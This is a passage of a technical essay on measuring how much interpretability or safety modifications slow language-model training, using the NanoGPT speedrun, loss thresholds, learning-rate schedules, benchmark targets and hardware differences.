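On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied factors into sums, data efficiency accounts for 88% of the gain. This is surprising for a contest that rewards only speed and whose records include so much work on GPU code. Some of the token savings required more memory. For example, competitors added tables of learned vectors, which greatly increase the number of parameters but require almost no arithmetic.

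Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), splits the gain differently. He had two AI coding tools, Claude and Codex, estimate the tokens and FLOPs that each record used, and found that training time had fallen almost in proportion to FLOPs. Gains that a FLOP count does not capture, such as better utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic, together contributed a factor of only about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026.

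The figures of 1.41 and 1.1 are compatible because they measure different things. The throughput gain of 1.41 includes reductions in arithmetic per token, which Gundlach counts as FLOP savings. Competitors shortened the stretch of text that most attention layers can see and removed some layers altogether, and both changes mean fewer operations per token. If Gundlach's 1.1 also holds for the period up to October 2025, arithmetic per token fell by a factor of about 1.28:

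19.3 ≈ 13.7 × 1.28 × 1.1

The last two factors are rough. Gundlach's figure covers a longer period, during which the speedup reached 31-fold by March 2026, according to METR, which evaluates AI systems. His figure also depends on FLOP estimates that AI tools made from the records' logs. On the speedrun's medium track he found a wider gap between FLOPs and time, though he still considers FLOPs a good proxy there.

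Engineering mattered more than the net factor of 1.1 suggests. Dividing the optimizer's work among the GPUs cut the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes, and upgrading PyTorch, the software library on which the code runs, then cut it to 12.0 in October 2024. In November, a more compact number format for intermediate results cut it from 8.2 to 7.8. Those three changes alone multiply to 1.33, so other changes must have lowered utilisation in the meantime. The optimizer's work was itself a recent addition, and competitors kept adding extra connections and lookups that move a lot of data and do little arithmetic. Engineers then recovered the lost speed. Someone who adds a safety modification to this code causes a similar loss of utilisation but has not yet done the engineering to recover it.

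FLOPs also track time less reliably when the software is immature. METR compares two estimates of progress since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. Parker Whitfill estimates a 707-fold total speedup on fixed hardware, including gains from 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention, an efficient program for computing attention. Gundlach estimates that cost fell about 75-fold. Both find that FLOP efficiency improved by about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, or roughly 27- to 41-fold over seven years. The remaining improvement is 17- to 26-fold in Whitfill's estimate and only 2- to 3-fold in Gundlach's. This almost tenfold difference may arise partly because Whitfill measured time and Gundlach measured cost.

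Gundlach's own calculation for 2019 to 2024 shows how uncertain this remainder is. He starts from a cost of $50,000 for the largest GPT-2, divides by 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for the fewer FLOPs in Karpathy's reproduction, and gets about $1,666. Karpathy spent $672. Gundlach credits the remaining factor, which he puts at roughly 2.25, to better software. He gets 2.25 if he uses the hardware factor of 11 from his appendix, but would get about 2.5 with 10. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many passes over the training text were used for GPT-2. Gundlach assumes 10, and reports that figures like 20 give a remainder below 1, which would mean that software had become worse. His hardware figure also uses an H100 peak that applies to 8-bit arithmetic, or to 16-bit arithmetic with a form of sparsity that language-model training rarely uses. With the ordinary 16-bit peak, the remainder would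 be about 4.5.

### Changes that affect one factor

Most modifications change several factors together. One speedrun record removed the first layer's feed-forward block, which accounts for about 4% of the arithmetic in a network of this size, but training time fell by only 0.5%, probably because the smaller network needed more tokens. A few modifications change almost only one factor, which makes them useful for checking the method.

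The PyTorch upgrade is the simplest case, because it left the model and the text alone and improved only utilisation. TokenMonster, the smaller tokenizer that alexjc used outside the contest's rules, mainly reduced arithmetic per token, and the run was no more data-efficient than the record. The saving came from the output layer, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a network the size of GPT-2 small, that layer holds about 39 million of the 124 million parameters, so halving the vocabulary removes roughly 16% of the arithmetic. Training time fell by only 7%, so measuring in FLOPs would have overstated the benefit. A likely reason for the difference is that a record set one week earlier had already moved the output layer to faster 8-bit arithmetic, so the new tokenizer removed operations that were already among the fastest in the network.

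Token counts are also comparable only if both tokenizers average about the same amount of text per token, as these two do. Otherwise the experimenter would have to count bytes and measure loss per byte.

The Muon optimizer mostly affects data efficiency. For each matrix of parameters, an ordinary optimizer proposes an update that is often dominated by a few directions. Muon rescales the update so that all directions have about the same strength. *Modded-NanoGPT* credits it with about 1.5 times better sample efficiency than Adam for less than 2% extra time. If Muon were a safety modification, it would need 1/1.5 of the tokens and 1.02 times as long per token:

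slowdown factor = (1 / 1.5) × 1.02 = 0.68

Its price would be −33% in tokens and −32% in time.

In the published code, Muon rescales each update in five rounds of three matrix multiplications. For a square matrix with m rows, each multiplication takes about 2m³ FLOPs, so the five rounds take about 30m³. Training that matrix on a batch of B tokens takes about 6m²B FLOPs, so Muon's overhead is about 5m/B. With m = 768, the width of GPT-2 small, and a batch of 524,288 tokens, the overhead is only 0.7%.

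The early versions did not achieve this. Muon's first record cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a factor of 1.26, whereas a slowdown factor of 0.68 would imply 1.47. One cause was probably duplicated work. If each of eight GPUs computes the whole update, the extra arithmetic per GPU is eight times what it would be if they split the work, or about 6%, and these small multiplications use the chip inefficiently. Within two weeks of the first record, Jordan divided the work among the GPUs, which made the run 14% shorter. Any timing of Muon before then would have included the overhead that this change removed.

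### How batch size trades steps against tokens

A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the parameters should change, so the model needs fewer steps. But it uses more tokens per step, and beyond a certain size the extra accuracy is hardly worth having. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, describe the trade-off with a simple formula. Let S be the number of steps and E the number of examples, or here tokens, needed to reach a given loss. Then

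(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the minimum number of steps training would take to reach the target loss with an enormous batch, and E_min is the minimum number of tokens it would take with a tiny batch. The ratio E_min/S_min is the critical batch size. Training at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens.

In an invented example, a model needs at least 2,000 steps and at least 1 billion tokens to reach the target loss, so its critical batch size is 500,000 tokens.

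| Batch size (tokens) | Steps to the threshold | Tokens to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 10,000 | 1.25 billion |
| 500,000 | 4,000 | 2 billion |
| 2,000,000 | 2,500 | 5 billion |

Increasing the batch size from 500,000 tokens to 2 million reduces the number of steps by 37.5% but increases the number of tokens by 150%. If the modified model used the larger batch and the baseline used the smaller one, the modification would appear to cause these changes even if it had no effect. The experimenter can avoid this by using the same batch size for both models, or by tuning it separately for each and reporting time.

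Using the same batch size for both models is fair only if the modification doesn't change the critical batch size. In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019) counted the steps that various networks needed to reach a fixed error at many batch sizes, retuning the settings each time. At first, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps. The benefit then shrank and vanished, but the batch size at which this happened differed widely between networks, training algorithms and datasets. An interpretable architecture could therefore look worse than it is at a batch size that suits the baseline.

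The Muon optimizer, for example, affects the trade-off. Essential AI (2025), in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, found that Muon stays data-efficient far beyond the critical batch size, better than AdamW, a common version of Adam. A comparison at a small batch size would miss part of this advantage. That part would matter to a developer with many GPUs, because large batches are the easiest way to use more GPUs on one run.

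The best batch size also depends on the unit. Speedrun competitors want the shortest training time on eight GPUs, and twice in 2025 they set a record by reducing the batch size. The GPUs were already busy, so training on fewer tokens took less time. Someone training the same model on a thousand GPUs would probably use a larger batch to finish sooner, even though it would take more tokens.

### A hardware-neutral clock

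An academic group may have to train on whatever GPUs are free that week, so the raw training times of its runs aren't comparable. Kaddour and colleagues propose using reference system time instead. The experimenter chooses a reference machine and measures its average time per step over 1,000 training steps. The full run can then happen on any machine, and its reference system time is the number of steps it took multiplied by that average.

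Suppose a baseline reaches the threshold after 5,100 steps and a modified model after 5,600, both on borrowed GPUs. On the reference machine, a step takes 0.22 seconds for the baseline and 0.24 for the modified model. The reference times are then 1,122 and 1,344 seconds, so the slowdown factor is 1.20, the product of 1.10 for the extra steps and 1.09 for the extra time per step.

The procedure in effect measures data efficiency on cheap hardware and throughput on the machine whose training time matters, so it is well suited to safety research on a small budget. The speedrun code supports this approach because, according to *Modded-NanoGPT*, changing the number of GPUs should not change how the model trains, unless memory runs out and the user has to shorten the sequences.

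However, a single average step time is enough only if all steps take about the same time. Recent speedrun code changes the batch size and the attention windows during training, so the experimenter would have to time each stage separately. The borrowed GPUs must also support the same number formats, or the model may need a different number of steps. The result also depends on the choice of reference machine, because a modification that needs a lot of memory traffic will look worse on a chip with slow memory. Kaddour and colleagues used two references, an RTX 3090 for one model and an A100 for the other.

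They used the clock to re-examine six methods meant to speed up training, training two language models, BERT and T5, for the equivalent of 6, 12 and 24 hours. With 24 hours of training, none of the methods beat the baseline in later tests. On a set of instruction-following tasks, for instance, T5 scored 39.5 with the baseline and 34.1 with Sophia, an optimizer that does extra work in each step. Layer stacking, which starts with a shallow network and later copies its layers to make a deeper one, beat the baseline by 38.9 to 34.2 after 6 hours but was no longer ahead after 24.

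Part of the problem with the original claims was that some papers plotted progress against steps, although the new method's steps took longer. But even when Kaddour and colleagues ignored the extra time per step, the baseline matched the methods with slower steps, so those methods had no advantage in steps either. Another cause was the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and which developers usually lower towards the end of a run. Models tend to reach their best loss only when it has been fully lowered. If both runs have schedules of 10,000 steps and the new method finishes sooner in minutes, the baseline's learning rate is still high at that moment. A shorter schedule might have let the baseline reach the same loss just as soon. Kaddour and colleagues therefore set the schedule in the same unit as the budget.

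### Which price matters to a developer

Two hypothetical modifications show how much the choice of unit can matter. Modification A is an interpretable attention mechanism that learns almost as fast as the standard one but runs on unoptimised GPU code. Modification B simplifies the network so that each token needs less arithmetic, but the model learns less from each one. The table gives each quantity relative to the baseline, followed by the resulting overheads.

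| | Tokens | FLOPs per token | Achieved FLOP/s | Price in tokens | Price in FLOPs | Price in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.02 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 2% | 7% | 53% |
| B | 1.30 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 30% | 4% | 4% |

A developer with plenty of text and a fixed number of GPUs should compare A and B by time, and would prefer B. On a 24-day run like SmolLM3's, A would add almost 13 days and B about one.

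If text is scarce, A would instead be the better choice, since it uses hardly any more text than the baseline. SmolLM3 trained on about 11 trillion tokens, and B would need another 3.3 trillion. A developer without them would have to repeat text, and a model usually gains less from each repetition. Q Labs imitates this situation in the Slowrun.

The developer also has to judge how long A's time overhead will last. Most of it comes from low utilisation, which better code might fix. If engineers raised A's achieved FLOP/s to 95% of the baseline's, the time overhead would fall from 53% to 13%. If they matched the baseline, it would fall to 7%, the same as A's FLOP overhead. The FLOP overhead is therefore a rough estimate of the time overhead that would remain after very good engineering, provided that the hardware can run the design efficiently at all.

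Estimates of how much time engineering can recover differ. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that optimisation for a particular machine could make a careless first implementation up to 20 times faster, and that a 3-fold speedup might still be available many months later. It also argues that these gains are limited because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on an earlier version of that essay, objects that utilisation in large training runs has varied by less than a factor of two in six years. The comment attributes this to growing clusters, where engineers have to work hard just to offset the extra communication.

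For a new architecture, these two views conflict less than they seem to. The large runs in the comment used mature code for standard transformers, whereas a research prototype is closer to the careless first implementation. If the baseline's utilisation has little room to improve and the prototype's has a lot, the gap should narrow once someone optimises the prototype.

The comment also warns against multiplying such gains together. FlashAttention made attention about three times faster but did not speed up other operations. If attention takes 20% of the time per step, making it three times faster shortens the step by 13%. An experimenter should therefore measure what share of each step the slow operation takes before counting on a future kernel.

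Some of the gap may never close. Unstructured sparse networks remain slow because of how chips handle memory, and better software can only partly compensate. There is also a social obstacle, because methods that seem to train faster attract more users, who then optimise them further, as Dehghani and colleagues observe. An interpretable design that starts with a 53% overhead may never attract the engineers who could reduce it to 13%.

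## Setting the loss threshold

Two of the three ratios in the slowdown factor, those for arithmetic per token and achieved FLOP/s, stay about the same however long training lasts. The ratio for tokens can change as the loss falls, so a modification may slow training slightly to one loss threshold and a great deal to a lower one, or slow training to one and speed it up to another. A researcher who adopts the speedrun's target of 3.28 therefore needs to know how much the measured slowdown depends on that threshold.

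### Three ways the price can depend on the threshold

In training on fresh text, the validation loss after D tokens roughly follows

L(D) = E + A·D^(−β)

E is the loss floor, the value that a model of a given size and design approaches as its training data grows without limit. A sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and β sets how fast it comes down. Setting L(D) equal to L* and solving for D gives the number of tokens the model needs:

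D = (A / (L* − E))^(1/β)

The simplest kind of modification multiplies the training time needed to reach any given loss by a constant k. A model that learned nothing from one document in twelve would behave this way, with k = 12/11, so it would need 9% more training time. This percentage is the same at every threshold, but the gap between the two loss curves shrinks as training continues. With the invented values E = 2.5 and β = 0.3, the modified model is about 0.02 nats behind when the baseline's loss is 3.28 and only 0.003 nats behind when it is 2.60. Someone looking at the curves could easily think the modified model was catching up.

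A modification can also limit what the network is able to learn. An interpretable design might be unable to represent some pattern in text, which would raise its floor from E to E + δ. If A and β stay the same, dividing one model's token count by the other's gives

slowdown factor = ((L* − E) / (L* − E − δ))^(1/β)

With δ = 0.02, the modification increases training time by 9% at a threshold of 3.28. The increase is small because 0.02 is small compared with the 0.78 nats between the threshold and the baseline's loss floor. At a threshold of 2.60, which is only 0.10 nats above that floor, the increase is 110%. The modified model never reaches a threshold of 2.52 or lower.

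Finally, the two loss curves can cross, for example if the modified model learns slowly at first but has a lower floor. In the last column of the table, the modified model's A is 4% larger than the baseline's and its floor is 0.02 nats lower. The curves cross at a loss of 3.0, so the modified model takes longer than the baseline to reach a threshold above 3.0 but less time to reach one below it.

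| Threshold | Baseline's tokens, relative to 3.28 | Price with a constant multiplier | Price with a raised floor | Price with crossing curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.28 | 1 | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| 2.92 | 7.9 | 9% | 18% | −2% |
| 2.60 | 940 | 9% | 110% | −38% |
| 2.52 | 200,000 | 9% | Never arrives | −89% |

A single measurement at 3.28 cannot distinguish the constant multiplier from the raised floor. The difference matters because developers often train much closer to the floor than speedrun competitors do. The October 2025 speedrun record used about 6 training tokens per parameter, while SmolLM3 used about 3,600. If an interpretable design has a higher floor, the extra training time measured at 3.28 will understate the extra time such a developer would need.

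For small gaps in loss there is a handy approximation. If the modified model is g nats behind the baseline after the same number of tokens, then

price ≈ g / (β × (L* − E))

On the invented curve, 0.001 nats at a threshold of 3.28 corresponds to about 0.4% of the training run. *Modded-NanoGPT* reports that four speedrun records from May to July 2025 probably averaged 3.281, above the target of 3.28. The competitors had changed only the systems code, so the rules exempted them from statistical tests. Two of those records were about 0.4% faster than the ones before them, so missing the target by 0.001 nats could account for the whole improvement.

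### A small loss gap with a 20% price

Low-precision arithmetic raises the same problem as a safety modification, because it makes each operation faster but the model slightly worse. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, from scratch while rounding most of the numbers in its matrix multiplications to 4 bits. They counted the steps needed to reach a loss of 3.34, MLPerf's target for this model. The ordinary 16-bit run took 15,360 steps, and the 4-bit run took 18,432, 20% more. A correction that stops weights from flickering between neighbouring rounded values reduced this to 16,128 steps, 5% more than the 16-bit run. Yet after 16,128 steps, the losses of the uncorrected and corrected 4-bit runs were only 0.014 and 0.007 nats higher than that of the 16-bit run.

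These estimates of extra training time are imprecise because Wang and colleagues measured the validation loss only every 768 steps, which is 5% of the baseline's run. A 5% increase means that the corrected run reached the target one checkpoint later than the baseline, and the true figure could be anywhere from just above 0% to about 10%. The uncorrected run was within 0.002 nats of the target after 16,128 steps but needed three more checkpoints to reach it, so part of its 20% increase may be chance. Measuring more often near the threshold and interpolating between measurements would give a better estimate.

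The two 4-bit curves also crossed. Earlier in training, the version without the correction did as well as the corrected one or slightly better, and the correction helped only towards the end. An experimenter who set a higher loss threshold would have dropped the correction. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes similar behaviour in image classifiers, where the error curves for different number formats may separate only after tens of passes over the data, and some formats never match the final error of full precision. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of optimizers in which Muon did best on shorter runs and two others overtook it on longer ones.

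### Reporting a run that never arrives

AlgoPerf assigns an infinite training time to any entry that misses the target within the time limit. This is reasonable for a ranking, but it discards information that a developer could use. If an experimenter stops the modified run at three times the baseline's training time and it hasn't reached the threshold, the report should state that training time increased by more than 200%, along with the time budget and the lowest loss the modified model reached. That loss can serve as a second threshold. The baseline reached it too, so the experimenter can calculate the increase in training time to that loss.

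Another option is to extrapolate. For runs that missed the target, Kasimbeg and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form as L(D), with time in place of tokens, to the best validation result so far. They gave a run credit only if it was projected to reach the target within twice the time limit. A cap like this is necessary because projections become very sensitive to the fitted floor when the target is close to it. In the example above, the modified model has a floor of 2.52. If the fit put it at 2.53, the projected number of tokens to reach 2.60 would rise by 56%. A report should therefore list projected figures separately from measured ones and include the range of floors that fit the data.

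Sometimes only some of the repeated runs reach the target loss. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) reran several of the leading entries, most of them five times. One entry reached its target in only three of five runs, and another in four. Averaging only the successful runs would make an unreliable modification look fast. It is better to report the share of runs that succeeded and the median time over all runs, counting each failure as infinite. The median is finite as long as more than half of the runs succeed.

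### The learning-rate schedule trap

The formula for L(D) works better for comparing complete runs of different lengths than for describing the path of a single run, because the loss at any moment also depends on the learning rate. One common schedule keeps the learning rate high for most of the run and lowers it at the end. While it is high, the parameters bounce around good values, which hides part of the model's progress. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) shows that under this schedule the loss starts to fall much faster as soon as the learning rate begins to drop.

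A long run crosses L* later than the shortest run that finishes at L*, because the shorter run would have lowered its learning rate sooner.

Suppose that the baseline and the model with the raised floor both train for 10,000 steps, and that the baseline ends at a loss of 3.26 and the modified model at 3.28. If the loss falls steadily by 0.15 nats over the last 2,000 steps, the baseline crosses 3.28 about 270 steps before the end, so the modification seems to add 2.7% to the training time. But a shorter baseline run with its own complete schedule would end at 3.28 after about 9,170 steps, so the modification really adds 9%. The first estimate misses most of the added time because the loss falls so steeply at the end of the schedule that the two models cross 3.28 within a few hundred steps of each other.

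Mismatched schedules can also make one method look faster than another when it isn't. Dahl and colleagues trained an image classifier with the same optimizer and settings for 186,666 steps and for 233,333 steps, 20 times each. The median errors were 22.7% and 22.6%, and the variation between repeats was much larger than this difference. If someone used the longer schedule for a baseline and the shorter one for a new method, the new method would seem to need 20% fewer steps even if it did nothing. Dahl and colleagues suspect that many published results resemble the longer run, because researchers who want the lowest error have no reason to look for the shortest run that achieves it.

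Roland and colleagues' compute ratio matches a modified model's final loss to a point on the baseline's training curve, and it carries the same risk wherever the baseline's learning rate was falling. The 4-bit experiment has a different problem, which is that its schedule allowed for 1.2 million steps, so the learning rate was still almost at its peak when the runs reached the target after 15,000 to 18,000 steps. The comparison is fair because this was true of all the runs. But developers normally finish training with a low learning rate, where the gap between 4-bit and 16-bit arithmetic could be different.

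The most direct remedy is to tune the run length separately for each model, so that each finishes its full schedule just below L*. Speedrun competitors already do this for their own code. A researcher who adds a modification to that code has to retune the run length, because the old length was tuned for the unmodified model.

The alternative is to train each model at several lengths, record only the final losses and interpolate. For the two models in the example, the results would be:

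| Length of run (steps) | Baseline's final loss | Modified model's final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 3.313 | 3.333 |
| 10,000 | 3.260 | 3.280 |
| 12,500 | 3.211 | 3.231 |

Interpolation on a logarithmic scale of steps gives about 9,190 steps for the baseline to reach a loss of 3.28. The modified model takes 10,000, so the modification adds about 9% to the number of steps, as expected. Losses from the middle of a run cannot replace the final ones. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* reports that curves fitted to intermediate checkpoints are wrong because the learning rate has been falling for a different length of time at each one.

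Training at three lengths doesn't require three full runs if the learning rate is constant until the last fifth of each run. The experimenter can train once at the constant rate for 10,000 steps, save the model after 6,400, 8,000 and 10,000 steps, and finish training each copy with its own learning-rate decay. This takes 16,100 steps per model, compared with 30,500 for three separate runs.

*A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) proposes a formula that predicts the loss under untried schedules, which could further reduce the number of runs. The experimenter should fit the formula separately to each model, because a modification may change how the loss responds to the learning rate. The best schedule that the formula produced ended at a lower loss than well-tuned versions of the common schedule, so the time to target depends on the schedule's shape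 as well as its length.

Some optimizers avoid this problem by doing without a schedule. Schedule-Free AdamW keeps a running average of the parameters and evaluates that average, so the length of the run doesn't have to be fixed in advance. It ranked first among the 13 entries that Kasimbeg and colleagues compared, although it reached the target on only six of the nine tasks. With such an optimizer, the time at which the loss crosses the threshold doesn't depend on a planned run length. The measured increase in training time would then apply to training with that optimizer, and it might be different for a developer who uses an ordinary schedule.

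### How public benchmarks chose their targets

The organisers of the large time-to-target contests all wanted targets near the best results of the day, for reasons that also apply to safety modifications. DAWNBench required an image classifier's top five guesses to include the right label for 93% of the validation images. Coleman and colleagues found that accuracy in the DAWNBench and MLPerf results varied most between runs early in training and less near the target.

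For MLPerf, Mattson and colleagues set the thresholds from experiments with reference code. They kept some slightly below the best published results so that runs would reach them consistently. They rejected lower thresholds, which would have required less compute, because competitors could then have used shortcuts that damage the final model and because training times would have varied more from run to run. The organisers also raised some thresholds as methods improved. For example, the accuracy threshold for image classification rose from 74.9% to 75.9% between the first two rounds.

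MLPerf still uses targets of this kind, but its largest tasks now cover only a short stretch of training. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave brought DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, to the target quality in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs. That is about 276 GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of what full training takes. A short stretch is enough for comparing hardware because the model stays the same, but it would show little about how much a safety modification slows training later on.

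AlgoPerf has the most systematic procedure. For each task, Dahl and colleagues tried 200 settings of each of four standard optimizers, with a time limit of 75% of what competitors would get. They took the setting with the best validation result, ran it 20 more times and used the median result as the target, so that one lucky run could not set it. A researcher can copy this on a small scale by tuning the baseline for a fixed budget, rerunning the best setting several times and taking the median final loss as L*. The baseline reaches L* within that budget in only about half of its runs, so it is sensible to give the timed runs a slightly longer budget, as AlgoPerf does.

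Dahl and colleagues call the procedure a mirror image of the benchmark, since the optimizers first compete for the best result in a fixed time and competitors then race to match that result. They suggest that organisers could alternate between the two, using the winning entries to set harder targets. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), which analyses AlgoPerf's first competition, notes minor changes to some targets since the original publication.

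Kasimbeg and colleagues tested how much AlgoPerf's results depend on the targets. When they made every target 12% easier, one version of Muon rose from sixth place to first. It had narrowly missed many of the original targets and received no credit for those tasks. The overall scores changed less than the ranking, which suggests that part of the instability came from close competition and from the rule that a missed target counts as an infinite training time.

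Loosening targets by the same percentage also affects training time very differently across tasks. With targets 10% easier, a standard optimizer needed only 5% of its original time on ad-click prediction, but 75% on language modelling. The language target is a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of about 22.3, which corresponds to a loss of 3.10 nats. Making the perplexity target 10% easier raises the loss threshold by 0.095 nats. Loosening the loss threshold itself by 10% would raise it more than three times as much, from 3.10 to 3.41 nats.

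### Reporting several thresholds

One threshold is enough when the effect is large. *Parallelism Strategy Chaining for Fast Training Convergence* (2026), a study of how to divide training among GPUs, reports the time to a perplexity of 30 and says that other settings show similar trends. Its method was 4.2 times faster than the alternatives on average for one model, and a moderate change of target is unlikely to reverse that result. The choice of threshold can more easily change the result for a safety modification that adds 5% or 10% to training time, so the increase should be reported at several thresholds or as a curve against loss.

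The curve takes little extra work. An experimenter who has trained both models at several lengths to avoid the schedule trap can read off the percentage of extra training time at any loss that both sets of runs cover. The spread of lengths matters most. For the raised floor in the example, doubling the baseline's tokens beyond the 3.28 threshold increases the percentage from 9% to 11%, a change that noise could easily hide. Quadrupling them increases it to 14%. With runs that span at least a factor of four, the experimenter has a fair chance of seeing whether the percentage is constant, rising or falling.

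Choosing the thresholds before training the modified model prevents the experimenter from picking the most flattering one. A simple rule is to use the baseline's final losses after a quarter, a half and all of the available budget. The lowest threshold is the best headline figure, even if the modified model never reaches it, because it is closest to the loss at which developers stop training. Listing the baseline's token count beside each threshold lets developers judge how far their own training would go beyond the measurements.

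A rise in the extra training time is not enough to show that the modification has raised the loss floor. A badly chosen learning rate can produce the same pattern, and a fit to three or four points rarely gives a good estimate of the floor. But whatever the cause, a rise from 9% to 14% is a warning that the extra time may be greater still in longer runs.

### What equal loss certifies

Two models with the same validation loss predict the validation text equally well on average, but they may be good at different parts of it. Suppose a new attention mechanism is poor at retrieving names from earlier in a document, and its loss is 0.5 nats higher on the 2% of tokens where this matters. An improvement of about 0.01 nats on all the other tokens would cancel out the increase, although users would probably notice the missing names more. Brunborg's 6.7-second speedrun record is an extreme example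 of this problem, because a lookup table supplied much of its low loss. Researchers can catch some of these differences with little extra work by reporting the loss separately for groups of tokens, such as repeated names, numbers and code.

There is some evidence that models trained to reach a target quickly are as good as others at the task itself. Coleman and colleagues tested fast DAWNBench and MLPerf image classifiers on 2,864 newly collected photographs. The classifiers did about as well as a standard pretrained model, or better, so competitors had not simply tuned them to the validation images. But this test used new examples of the same task, and models with equal loss on web text could still differ in their ability to answer questions.

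Karpathy's nanochat leaderboard shows how hard it is to tell with small models whether a lower loss means a higher test score. Its first three entries had validation losses of 0.748, 0.745 and 0.746 bits per byte, and CORE test scores of 0.2585, 0.2578 and 0.2602. The entry with the lowest loss had the lowest score, but the three scores differ by at most 0.0024, and the scores of Karpathy's seven identical ClimbMix runs had a spread seven times as wide. With that much noise, it would take roughly a hundred runs of each version to detect a true difference of 0.0024 reliably.

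Many tests can't measure progress in models as small as those in the speedrun. *Crown, Frame, Reverse* (2025), which compares ways of varying the size of a network's layers, planned to use standard benchmarks. It relied on perplexity instead because early experiments with 4 billion training tokens showed no sign of learning on any benchmark. It also describes an earlier set of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, none of which improved on a test of science questions in the first 10 billion tokens, the point where even Karpathy's original speedrun baseline stopped. The models' accuracy then rose from 0.2 to between 0.6 and 0.8 by 100 billion tokens.

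The difficulty comes partly from how tests score weak models. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on training a 300-billion-parameter model, found that early in training a model gives nearly the same probability to each answer option, so its scores fluctuate. Comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts, instead of labels such as A and B, separated the options better and made progress look steadier. Experimenters who want test scores for small models should use this kind of scoring.

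A test score can also replace loss as the target, as it does in nanochat. Training time is then tied to an ability that people care about more directly than loss, but the measurement is less reliable. If the score fluctuates, a model tested more often has more chances to pass by luck, so both models need the same testing schedule and repeated runs. The result also depends on which test is used, since a modification might slow progress on science questions and leave reading comprehension unaffected.

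MLPerf's image segmentation task stops the clock only when the model reaches two targets, one for drawing boxes around objects and one for tracing their outlines. A similar rule for language models could require a validation loss of L* and a minimum test score. With small models, noise in the test score would often decide when the clock stopped, so it is better to time the runs by loss and test the finished models afterwards. If the modified model scores clearly lower over repeated runs at the same loss, the extra training time measured at equal loss understates the modification's effect. The experimenter can then train the modified model further to see how much more time it needs to match the baseline's score.

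## Fixing the hardware, the kernels and the clock

A training recipe can reach similar quality on very different chips. *nanochat-jax* reports a CORE test score of 0.2695 for a nanochat model trained on eight of Google's TPU v6e chips. Five runs of a version on nanochat's leaderboard averaged 0.2690 on eight H100s. Training time doesn't carry over between machines like this, because the achieved FLOP/s in the three-factor identity depends on the chip and the quality of the GPU code, and a modification can suit one machine much better than another. How the experimenter measures the time can also shift the result by a few per cent.

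### Why the price differs between machines

Most of an H100's speed comes from matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. In 16-bit arithmetic they can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, compared with about 134 trillion for the chip's general-purpose circuits. If a safety modification uses an operation that can't be written as a matrix multiplication, each FLOP in that operation takes at least seven times as long.

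Many operations don't even reach that speed, because the chip has to fetch the numbers from memory. An H100 moves about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so its matrix units could do almost 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Multiplying two tables of 16-bit numbers entry by entry requires only one operation for every six bytes moved, so the time it takes depends almost entirely on how fast the memory is.

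Such a modification can slow training by a larger percentage on newer chips. By specification, an H100 multiplies matrices 3.2 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, but its memory is only 1.6 times as fast. In the invented example below, a modification adds 10 milliseconds of memory-bound work to each training step on an A100.

| Chip and number format | Baseline's matrix multiplication | Baseline's memory-bound work | Added work | Extra time per step |
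|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 80 ms | 20 ms | 10 ms | 10% |
| H100, 16-bit | 25.2 ms | 12.2 ms | 6.1 ms | 16% |
| H100, 8-bit multiplication | 12.6 ms | 12.2 ms | 6.1 ms | 25% |

The added work takes less time on the H100, but the baseline speeds up more.

The benefit of 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) also depends on the shape of the network. NVIDIA's training software converts a layer to FP8 only if its input and output sizes are divisible by 16. The conversion takes time, so FP8 speeds up training mainly in networks with a few large matrix multiplications. PyTorch's developers trained Llama 4 Scout 1.3 times faster with an 8-bit format on NVIDIA's GB200 chips. They kept the output layer in 16-bit because it was too sensitive to rounding, and two of the attention mechanism's matrices because they were too small to benefit. An interpretable design that splits large matrices into many small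 ones could lose the whole speedup. Each of its steps would then take 30% longer than the baseline's 8-bit step, even if the two were equally fast in 16-bit.

Low-precision methods don't transfer automatically between chips either. Google's *Inside the optimization of FP8 training on Ironwood* describes scaling methods that its engineers developed for the Ironwood TPU. In nanochat, 8-bit training made each step slightly less effective, as in the 4-bit experiment described earlier, but the steps were so much faster that training finished sooner. An experimenter who changes the number format therefore has to remeasure both the token counts and the speed.

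Communication between GPUs also affects how much time a modification adds. In most multi-GPU training, each GPU processes part of the batch, and the GPUs then combine their results to update the parameters. A modification that adds parameters gives them more to exchange. This adds no time on a single GPU, little over the fast links inside a server, and more over the slower links between servers.

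Depending on the code, the training time a modification adds can grow unevenly with its size. The speedrun's Muon optimizer distributes matrices of equal size among eight GPUs. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* explains that the program adds padding if the number of matrices in a group isn't a multiple of eight. Adding one matrix to a group that needs no padding could therefore require as much communication as adding eight.

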